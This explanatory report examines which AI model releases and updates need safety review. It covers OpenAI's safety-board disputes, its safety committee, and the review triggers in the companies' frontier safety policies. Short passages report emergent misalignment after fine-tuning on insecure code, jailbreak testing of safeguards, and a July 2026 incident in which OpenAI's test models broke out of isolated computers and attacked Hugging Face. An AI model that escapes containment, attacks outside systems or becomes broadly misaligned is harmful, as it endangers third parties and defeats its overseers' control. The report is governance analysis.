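# Deciding which AI model releases and updates need safety approval

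## What counts as a release, and why some need approval

AI companies put out new models, and change the ones they already sell, every few weeks. A *release* makes a model, or a changed version of it, available to the public, selected customers, or the company's own staff. An *update* changes a model or product that people already use. Some of these changes go before a safety board or a government reviewer first, but most do not. Somebody has to decide which ones need review, and people inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were already disagreeing about this in 2023.

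A *material change* is one important enough that the body responsible for safety should examine it before it takes effect. This definition is hard to apply, mostly because an AI product has many parts and a change to almost any of them can matter.

### The layers of one chatbot

Tern is an imaginary chatbot built around a model, a very large set of numbers (the "weights") that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. The *product wrapper* is everything else that users meet: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the tools the model can use, its memory, the filters that block certain questions and answers, and the rules on who may have an account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, makes the same distinction with real examples. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT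 is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

Tern's makers can change one layer and leave the rest alone.

| Layer | A change to Tern | Alters what it can do? | Alters what it tends to do? | Alters whom it reaches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | A new model replaces the old one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Further training on sample answers | Yes | Yes | No |
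| Smaller model trained on Tern's outputs | A cheap "Tern Mini" | Yes, usually downwards | Yes | Often, through the lower price |
| System prompt | New instructions on tone or taboo subjects | A little | Yes | No |
| Tools and memory | Tern gets a web browser | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Filters | A block on questions about viruses comes off | Yes, for users asking about viruses | Only in what users see | No |
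| Access | Accounts open to teenagers | No | No | Yes |
| Release of the weights | Anyone may download Tern | Yes, once others retrain it | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, and for good |
| Use inside the company | Engineers let Tern write company code | Yes, if staff give it extra tools | Yes, if staff remove limits | Yes: staff and internal systems |

Main training is the expensive layer. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so companies do it deliberately, and few would dispute that the result is a new model. A company can also measure the amount of calculation involved, or "compute". Raw compute understates progress, though, because algorithms improve too. *Effective compute* corrects for this and gives a rough measure of how far a model has advanced. If the second Tern used twice the compute of the first, and its algorithms got twice as much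 out of each calculation, its effective compute grew fourfold.

*Post-training* covers all the training that comes after the main run, whether to shape behaviour or to add skills. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. It can change a model a great deal and costs far less than the main run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed improvements that developers make after the initial training, including tools, better prompts and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model plan and act in steps). They estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain as each improvement. Most were equivalent to more than five times the original training compute, and some to more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% as much as the original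 training. These gains were measured on benchmarks, and different improvements help on different tasks, so the figures should not be multiplied together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress from January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computation while they answer, and less from size alone.

What a model tends to do can change with even less effort, and in ways its makers never intended. A well-behaved model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may start to praise dictators and suggest crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect goes away if they present the same code as teaching material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect, in one open model of 14 billion parameters,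 to a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the measured rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model without fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Other teams have found emergent misalignment across model families and sizes, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as still contested. The security course result makes it hard to draw a line between large and small changes, because it shows that two fine-tuning runs can use the same code and about the same compute, yet only one makes the model broadly misaligned.

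"Distillation" means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Tern Mini, made this way, is a new set of weights, but its makers may think of it as Tern at a lower price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have used distillation to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Outsiders can also distill a model by collecting its answers.

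The safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, and those about cyberattacks, to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. In tests that did not include attempts to evade the filters, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. A reviewer who looked only at the weights would have counted the two products as one release, even though customers could do different things with each.

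Layers also interact. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing a card game, the notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as an older model's. So a safety group that approved note-keeping for last year's Tern has learned little about how it will affect this year's.

Releasing Tern's weights differs from other kinds of release because the company cannot undo it. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model and run it without the company's filters. By contrast, the company can withdraw Tern from internal use, but the public knows little about systems that developers run only for themselves.

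Ordinary updates can be nearly as hard to see. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 connection points through which ten providers give customers access to models. The checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 connection points. Of these changes, 34 involved models whose weights are public, so the count probably reflects the habits of hosting firms more than those of the leading developers. A statistical shift in the outputs also doesn't show that anything dangerous happened. Providers change models to make safety fixes, save money or rearrange their infrastructure, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out, and they often tell no one.

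### The trigger and the decision

A *trigger* is the condition that sends a release to review. It does not determine whether reviewers approve the release, ask for more tests or refuse it. A quick approval does not show that the review was unnecessary. A release that does not meet the condition has not been reviewed, so it cannot be assumed safe.

Testing a model is also different from deciding whether to release it. Quartz (2026) reported that, before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the models and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that works against the safeguards generally. Anthropic said the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. The testers supplied evidence, but Anthropic decided to launch despite that progress, which may well have been reasonable.

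Several bodies could review a release. An internal safety group is quick and knows the product, but it answers to the executives who want the product released. A committee of the board of directors can overrule those executives if someone brings it the case. An outside auditor is more independent, but usually has a contract with the company. Governments can compel developers to comply, but they often lack the developers' expertise and access to information.

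Before a change goes to anyone for approval, somebody has to judge whether it meets the trigger. In this report, the *classifier* is the person or body that makes this judgment, not the automatic filter that engineers call by the same name. In many companies, the natural classifier is the team that built the change and wants to ship it.

The wording of a rule affects how much discretion the person classifying a release has. A *bright-line threshold* is a trigger that someone can check by measurement or against a list, such as training compute above a set amount or any release of weights. A *judgment standard* uses general words, such as "substantially modified", which someone must apply to the facts. Both are open to *gaming*, which means arranging, describing or timing a change so that it escapes review without being any less risky. For example, a developer can split one large update into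 several to stay below a numerical threshold, or describe a new model as a refresh to avoid review under a judgment standard.

Any trigger that measures change also needs a *reference version*, the earlier version to compare with. Suppose Tern's makers must seek review when its score on a test of hacking skill rises by 10%, and each monthly update raises the score by 3%. If the reference is the last version that reviewers examined, the fourth update needs review because the total rise has reached 12.6%, but if the reference is the previous month's version, no update ever does. *Cumulative drift* is a large total change made of steps that each fall below the trigger. Existing safety tests are poorly suited to catching it because they score a model at a single point, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* observes, and so don't separate old flaws from ones that a fine-tune has just introduced.

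### Two ways of getting it wrong

A trigger can send harmless changes to review or let dangerous ones through. Reviewing harmless changes takes staff time and delays them, and the delay can itself be a safety problem when the change is a fix. For example, Anthropic set Fable 5's filters cautiously, knowing they would catch some innocent requests, and planned to narrow them after launch. A trigger that covered "any change to the filters" would delay that narrowing, which deserves review, but it would also delay an urgent patch against a new jailbreak.

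Missing a dangerous change does no harm on most days but may do a great deal on one of them. This error is easy to neglect because unnecessary reviews can far outnumber missed dangers. Suppose Tern's makers ship 500 changes in a year, ten of them dangerous, and their trigger catches nine of the ten but also flags one in ten harmless changes. Reviewers then see 58 changes, 49 of them harmless. Everyone at the company can see those 49 unnecessary reviews, but nobody notices the dangerous change that got through unless it causes harm, so the pressure is always to narrow the trigger.

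Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to regulate at all. Early action may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### Rules, standards and who pays for them

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the long-running legal argument over numbers and general words as a question of cost and timing. A legislature can forbid driving above 55 miles an hour or driving at an excessive speed. The speed limit is a rule, because officials settle its content before anyone drives. The ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court settles its content afterwards, when it considers a particular driver on a particular road. Somebody has to work out which speeds are dangerous in either case. With a rule, the lawmaker does that work once, in advance. With a standard,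 every careful driver has to guess what a court would hold, and the courts have to decide again in each case that reaches them.

The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends a good deal on how often it will be applied. Suppose Tern's makers need 400 hours to write and test a rule on which changes to the system prompt require review, and one hour to apply it each time. A standard ("significant changes") takes 20 hours to write and 20 hours of argument per change. The two take the same total time at 20 changes, and after that the rule takes less. A busy company might make 20 changes to a prompt within months. It might release a model's weights only once in several years, in circumstances quite unlike the last time, so a detailed rule that took 400 hours to write and test would be used only once. Rules are therefore better suited to frequent, similar cases than to rare, varied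 ones, where a standard takes less work. Rules have another advantage in Kaplow's account, because people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can easily find out what that is.

People usually complain that rules fit badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that its purpose does not cover, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose does cover. A compute threshold for fine-tuning would catch a long, routine run that improves Tern's Icelandic, but miss a run on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Kaplow rightly insisted on separating the question of fit from the question of timing. Bad fit comes from simplicity, and a detailed rule can be less simple than a standard that a judge applies crudely. Tern's makers could therefore add a list of sensitive kinds of training data, or a test of behaviour after each fine-tune, and still have a rule, though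 it would take more work to write.

Kaplow's framework assumes that the regulator can learn what compliance costs. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop that assumption, which changes how rules compare with standards. In their model, a precaution brings the public a fixed benefit. It costs some firms less than that benefit and others more, and only the firm knows its own cost. Suppose the benefit is 10 and the cost is either 6 or 18. A regulator who must write a rule in advance doesn't know which cost a firm faces, so requiring the precaution is worthwhile only if the chance that a firm has the low cost exceeds two thirds. (In general, the chance must exceed the high cost minus the benefit, divided by the high cost minus the low cost.) A regulator with a standard can watch what firms do in anticipation and infer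 their costs before fixing the requirement. The drawback is that some firms guess wrong and have to pay for adjustments.

This works when there are many small firms, none of which can change the outcome alone, but it can fail badly with one large firm. The firm takes little care at first because it knows that changes will be expensive later, and the regulator then doesn't require them because of the expense. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that a regulator in that position may do better to commit to a rule at the start.

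Advanced AI looks like the second case. A handful of companies build the most capable models. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses have built on is expensive, and published weights cannot be withdrawn at all. The biggest releases are rare and varied, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard, but they also come from a few powerful firms that can move first, which favours a rule.

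In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with general principles and adding rules over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, so detailed rules written now would soon be out of date and would encourage box-ticking. But they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and they accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions may prefer more rules from the outset. Their recommendation is conditional on regulators and third parties closely watching how companies apply the principles. Without that oversight, a company under a general standard would decide for itself how to classify its releases.

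## OpenAI's safety board and the models said not to need it

In 2021, before ChatGPT launched, OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which examined new models before release. This board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the next two years, people inside OpenAI disagreed several times about what the safety board had to review. In May 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard sworn testimony about one of those disagreements.

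### What sent a model to the joint board

Microsoft described the arrangement in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies had agreed on "capability thresholds", and a model that reached one needed review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", roughly its use in a product. Their teams prepared files on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, in some cases with results from outside testers. GPT-4 went through this process. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because at that stage it could add protections such as filters and measure whether they worked.

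Microsoft's paper doesn't give the capability thresholds, so it's unclear how precise the trigger was. The thresholds could have been scores on particular tests or general descriptions. "First release" is also open to argument when a company sells many versions of one model.

### Missing approvals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony calls for some caution because she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI. Still, the launch might have looked minor from inside the company, since ChatGPT put a chat window on a close relative of models that developers could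 already pay to use. The launch greatly increased the number of people using the model without changing much about what it could do.

The directors met in December to discuss GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Altman told them that the joint board had approved several of GPT-4's new features. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, found that some of those features lacked that approval. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises this account from Keach Hagey's reporting for *The Optimist*, a book about Altman. An executive can make a false statement like this carelessly or deliberately, and a review process has to cope with both.

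Toner could catch the error because an approval leaves a record. A director can ask for the document, and if nobody can produce it, the director has reason to doubt that the feature was approved. A claim that a feature doesn't *need* approval is much harder to check, because the joint board would have no papers on that feature whether the claim was right or wrong.

Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors. The people in India who received GPT-4's answers were as exposed to its faults as any later customer, even though a trial in one country can feel like preparation for a release, before the rules apply. Such a trial seems to count as downstream deployment under the wording that Microsoft published in 2023, though that may not have been the wording in force at the time.

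The India test also shows a weakness of sharing a board between two companies. Either company could give users access to the model, so either could decide alone that a particular use didn't need review. OpenAI's directors depended largely on their own executives to tell them about the test. A review rule will catch few violations if only one partner's staff keep it in mind, or if nobody has to report a missed review.

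### The disputed exemption

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the joint board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports this testimony, which came from a video deposition shown to the jury in *Musk v. Altman* on 6 May 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose, and his lawyers used the trial to attack Altman's honesty.

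She had checked at the time with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She found that the two men's accounts did not match, which she called "misalignment". As a precaution, she had the joint board review the model anyway.

News reports of the deposition don't name the new model. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the directors a long memo about Altman's conduct. According to his own deposition for the same case, the memo's evidence included screenshots from Murati about a disagreement between Altman and Kwon over GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board. The people and the board match Murati's account, so the model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023 as a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4.

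The memo helps identify the model, but it supports Murati's version of events less than it seems to. Sutskever got nearly all his evidence from her and did not check it with the others involved, so the two depositions provide only one witness's account and some messages from the time. Murati now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath, described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", and said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive when the directors fired him in November 2023. Someone trying to discredit Altman would probably have told the story differently.

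It may have been reasonable to think that GPT-4 Turbo could skip review. The joint board had already examined GPT-4. If the trigger was a capability threshold, and the cheaper version could do nothing dangerous that GPT-4 couldn't, a careful lawyer might have concluded that the earlier review covered both. There is also a good case for a new review, because a retrained model can behave differently from the one it replaces, even at the same level of skill, and a lower price brings in more users. Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review depends on which earlier version it was compared with and what the thresholds measured. Murati's testimony concerns the narrower question of whether the legal department had said what Altman told her it had said.

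It is also odd that the question went to the legal department. Lawyers can say whether an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft requires a review, but they are badly placed to say whether a model has become more dangerous. As executives repeat the lawyers' answer to one another, the point that a review isn't legally required can easily become a claim that the model doesn't need one.

Here the claim that the model didn't need approval seems to have been passed on by word of mouth. If the procedure had required Kwon to sign half a page naming the model, the version he was comparing it with, and his reason for placing it below the threshold, Murati could have asked Altman for that page. If it didn't exist, the model would have gone to review, and nobody would have had to decide whose memory was correct. The directors or Microsoft could also have read the reasoning later and disagreed with it.

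Murati had no such page, and her approach is a good default. When accounts of an exemption conflict, the model goes to review, since a needless review is usually the less serious mistake. But her example is not very reassuring, because she was one of the most senior people in the company and could ask its general counsel directly. An engineer told by the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared a model would probably have shipped it.

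### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May that he did not agree with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Musk's lawyers had cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner in cross-examining him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman's denial was a general defence of his character and did not answer Murati's specific claim about the legal department. OpenAI treated the whole lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor.

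In her own video testimony, Toner said that no single cause had led the directors to fire Altman, and described "a pattern of behavior" that involved his candour and his resistance to their oversight. Two years earlier, Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman could always produce an innocuous-sounding explanation, until the four directors who fired him concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. Toner lost her seat when Altman returned days after the firing, so she has a stake in this too. But her complaint points to a practical problem with any judgment standard. If the directors learn about a release only from the person who wants to make it, they can review only that person's description of it.

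On 18 May the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after about two hours because he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict did not settle whether Altman misled Murati. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled it, since the claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity and had little to do with how it decided which models needed safety approval.

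### A committee for "major" releases

OpenAI began to rebuild its review process within weeks of the firing. In December 2023 it published guidelines, the Preparedness Framework, that let the directors hold back a model the company's leaders considered safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). A staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, took on the routine work. In May 2024 OpenAI said the group reviewed reports on what models could do and made recommendations before deployment, a description that two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, quoted in a letter to Altman. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Microsoft ever formally closed the joint board.

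The Safety and Security Committee is a separate body made up of directors. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman announced the committee in May 2024 and was to lead it himself. The "old" safety body he had just dismantled was a team of researchers unconnected to the joint board. By September, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024), Altman had left the committee, and its powers had grown from making recommendations to delaying launches. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

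OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". The committee and the full board of directors would oversee "model launches" and could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. One of the first models the committee reviewed was o1.

The announcement does not define "major", and no public text seems to do so. The committee's power to delay covers launches in general, while the promised briefings cover only major ones. On paper, the committee could stop a minor release, but it has no assurance of hearing about one beforehand. The announcement also does not specify who decides which releases are major. The company's leaders presumably do, since they give the briefings, and Altman and Kwon reportedly disagreed about the same choice in 2023. A cheaper, faster version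 of an existing model would be an obvious candidate to be classed as not major.

A firmer rule isn't hard to write. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company's own review covers every "flagship" model that it adds to its service for OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. "Flagship" has the same defect as "major", but applying "every Phi release" takes almost no judgment, except about what counts as a release. An outsider could also find missed reviews by comparing a list of reviews with a list of Phi models.

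### The attorneys general's terms

The committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the original nonprofit would still control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of those conditions by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI, lists the ones that matter here:

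- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and oversees how the corporation handles safety and security in developing and deploying models.
- It has a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security".
- It can require the corporation to reduce a risk, and can halt a release.
- Its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may observe the corporation's board meetings.
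- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.

Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). Even if they did, the basis for those powers has changed. OpenAI gave the committee its 2024 remit in a blog post and could have changed it in another, but it has now made commitments to two state governments.

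However, it is no clearer than before which releases need approval. The terms that Not For Private Gain quotes cover actions related to "safety and security", whether or not a release is major. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reads that phrase or released the contract that contains the approval right. Read broadly, the phrase would cover a new system prompt for teenagers. Kolter seems to favour a broad reading, since he told O'Brien that the committee's concerns included the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. A narrower reading might limit the committee mostly to dangerous capabilities and stolen weights.

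There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted a release, but he testified at the trial that it had formally requested a delay twice. The committee also delayed other releases by asking for more information before its final review, and he said that nobody had pushed back. These delays involved only models that reached the committee, so they don't show how many changes never reached it or whether those changes should have.

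In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated computers on which it was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack, but OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation. A rule requiring approval only for launches would have missed the decisions about whether to continue the tests, although a right to approve actions "relating to safety and security" could plausibly cover them.

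The committee needs people as well as powers to check such judgments. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff assigned to help them oversee the corporation. Everyone on the committee except Kolter also sits on the corporation's board, and D'Angelo's company is a large customer of OpenAI. The committee can question the company's leaders about any model they bring to it. To find the models they left out, it would need a log of everything OpenAI ships or changes, with the reason each item did or did not go to review, and someone with time to read it.

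## What AI companies' own safety policies say triggers a review

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on which models they test for catastrophic risks and what must happen before release. These policies are largely voluntary, and the companies revise them often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

Early versions of the companies' safety policies called for a review when effective compute grew by a set multiple. Current versions use words such as "significant" and "material", which someone inside the company has to interpret. The compute thresholds had real defects, but anyone with the figures could tell whether a review was due, which is much harder now.

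### Multiples of effective compute

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute. It also called for tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to test often enough to notice any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

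The multiple determines how far a model can advance between tests, so each test has to give early warning. Anthropic originally wanted a model that passed to still be a sixfold scale-up away from the dangerous capability, which leaves a margin if the next test comes after a fourfold rise.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a fourfold increase in effective compute meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what four times the training compute would have produced. Effective compute can't be measured directly. To estimate it, engineers can plot how earlier models' scores rose with training compute and find where the new model's score falls on that curve. The estimate depends on which tests the engineers pick and on whether the curve keeps its shape when training methods change, so even this bright-line threshold needed some judgment.

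The choice of reference version can matter more than the choice of multiple. Suppose each update to Tern multiplies its effective compute by 1.2, and a fourfold increase triggers a review. If Tern's makers measure from the previous update, no update ever triggers a review. If they measure from the last version reviewed, the total increase is about 3.6-fold after seven updates and 4.3-fold after the eighth, which goes to review. A twofold trigger would catch the fourth update and a sixfold trigger the tenth. For growth *g* per update and a trigger *T*, the number of updates needed is log *T* divided by log *g*, rounded up (7.6 in the fourfold case, so eight updates).

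Anthropic's 2025 wording handled this well by comparing each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, so a quick preliminary check did not restart the count. OpenAI's twofold trigger named no reference version, so a team in a hurry could have picked one that kept the multiple below two. Anthropic also required a full assessment once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, whatever the model's multiple. If Tern's makers shipped an update every month, this rule would send the sixth to review at a total multiple of about 3.0, two months before the multiple alone would trigger one. Anthropic used a time limit because it had no good way to convert those improvements into effective compute.

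### Why the companies gave up the numbers

Anthropic (2026) is a public record of changes to the company's policy and includes a review of the first year. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic's methods could not predict it with any confidence. The company judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

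In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It explained that the three-month interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That is a reasonable complaint, since thoroughness matters more than punctuality. Still, Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because the rule set a date, and lateness is harder to establish under a rule that applies to models that are "significantly more capable".

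OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The change log doesn't include this among its twelve key changes, but the introduction suggests a reason. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", which let it release better models more often. A trigger based on training compute would miss many of those models. On Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single cheap improvement made after training would often exceed Anthropic's fourfold trigger, if the improvement could be measured in the trigger's units.

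Google DeepMind dropped its multiples in February 2025. It kept its "early warning" tests, which have alert levels set below the dangerous capability, but would now use its own judgment about how often to run them, testing more often if progress was too fast for the safety margin.

Anthropic kept the fourfold and six-month rules until February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. It argued mainly that if one developer pauses for safety and others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments the company wouldn't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's argument explains why it might not promise to stop when a model proves dangerous, but it is a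 much weaker reason to drop a rule about when to review a model, since a review takes only staff time and perhaps a few weeks.

The evidence against compute multiples is good, but it doesn't count against other numerical triggers. A company could require a review when a model's score on a hacking test rises by a set amount over the last reviewed version, or by a fixed date if that doesn't happen first. OpenAI already has most of what it would need. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", performance levels set in advance that suggest a model may have become dangerous. But OpenAI uses them to interpret results for models already under review, and its framework doesn't list them. Numerical triggers may also return in another form. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, OpenAI has suggested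 thresholds shared between companies and judged partly by how well a model predicts text, though the proposal doesn't set their values.

### The wording now

Four documents contain the current triggers. OpenAI has two, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it added in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025.

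| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | What the company compares with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing report addresses | Existing reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined"; also a check every six months | The last update of that model's report |
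| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, or internal use of one whose risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | First outside deployment of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | Earlier versions of the model |

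The triggers also differ in what they require. Under the Preparedness Framework, a covered model is tested and then goes to the Safety Advisory Group before release. Anthropic's trigger requires the company to publish an analysis, which is useful to outsiders but is not an approval.

### OpenAI's "plausible chance"

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

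A deployment is covered if it could plausibly reach a threshold and OpenAI hasn't already written up safeguards for the resulting risk. Section 3.2 of the framework gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances what is possible, including significant ones used only inside the company;
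- any significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing its weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The third example is the best in the list because it covers changes to the product wrapper and to access, which a compute multiple doesn't measure. The fourth is circular. OpenAI can discover an unexpected increase only by testing the update, but the framework requires tests only for covered updates, so an engineer who expects nothing unusual has no obligation to test.

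Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models that are distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one that did not cross the High threshold will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. That is sensible for a small speed improvement to a weak model, but the exemption covers fewer models now that capabilities have improved. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, High for cybersecurity, so the footnote doesn't cover a smaller model distilled from Sol. The framework sets no default for such models, which may now be most of what OpenAI releases.

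Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in April 2025 that the company had stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to fine-tune versions of its models for particular misuses, with safeguards removed, and test them to see the worst an attacker could do. The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. But a model that looks harmless in ordinary tests may be much more dangerous after a week of training on virology papers, and an attacker who stole the weights could do that training even if OpenAI never released them.

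OpenAI had answered a similar complaint from Adler in the Financial Times a few days earlier. It said there was no agreed method for this kind of fine-tuning and it was confident its own methods were the best it could manage. The first point is fair, since two teams could fine-tune the same model for the same misuse and get quite different results. But the lack of an agreed method is a reason to describe what OpenAI did and how far to trust it. It doesn't explain why the change log omitted the change, which was half of Adler's objection.

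The same newspaper report raised another problem with reference versions. OpenAI often ran its safety tests on a "checkpoint", a copy of the model saved partway through training, and then trained the model further before release. A former employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to what it launched. That may be true, but someone has to judge it each time, and the further training is itself an update that nobody reviewed.

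When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is an improvement on 2023, when the answer for GPT-4 Turbo seems to have been passed on by word of mouth. The framework also commits OpenAI to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. However, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without its participation. The group also decides only the cases that reach it, and a product team that sees no ambiguity will not ask.

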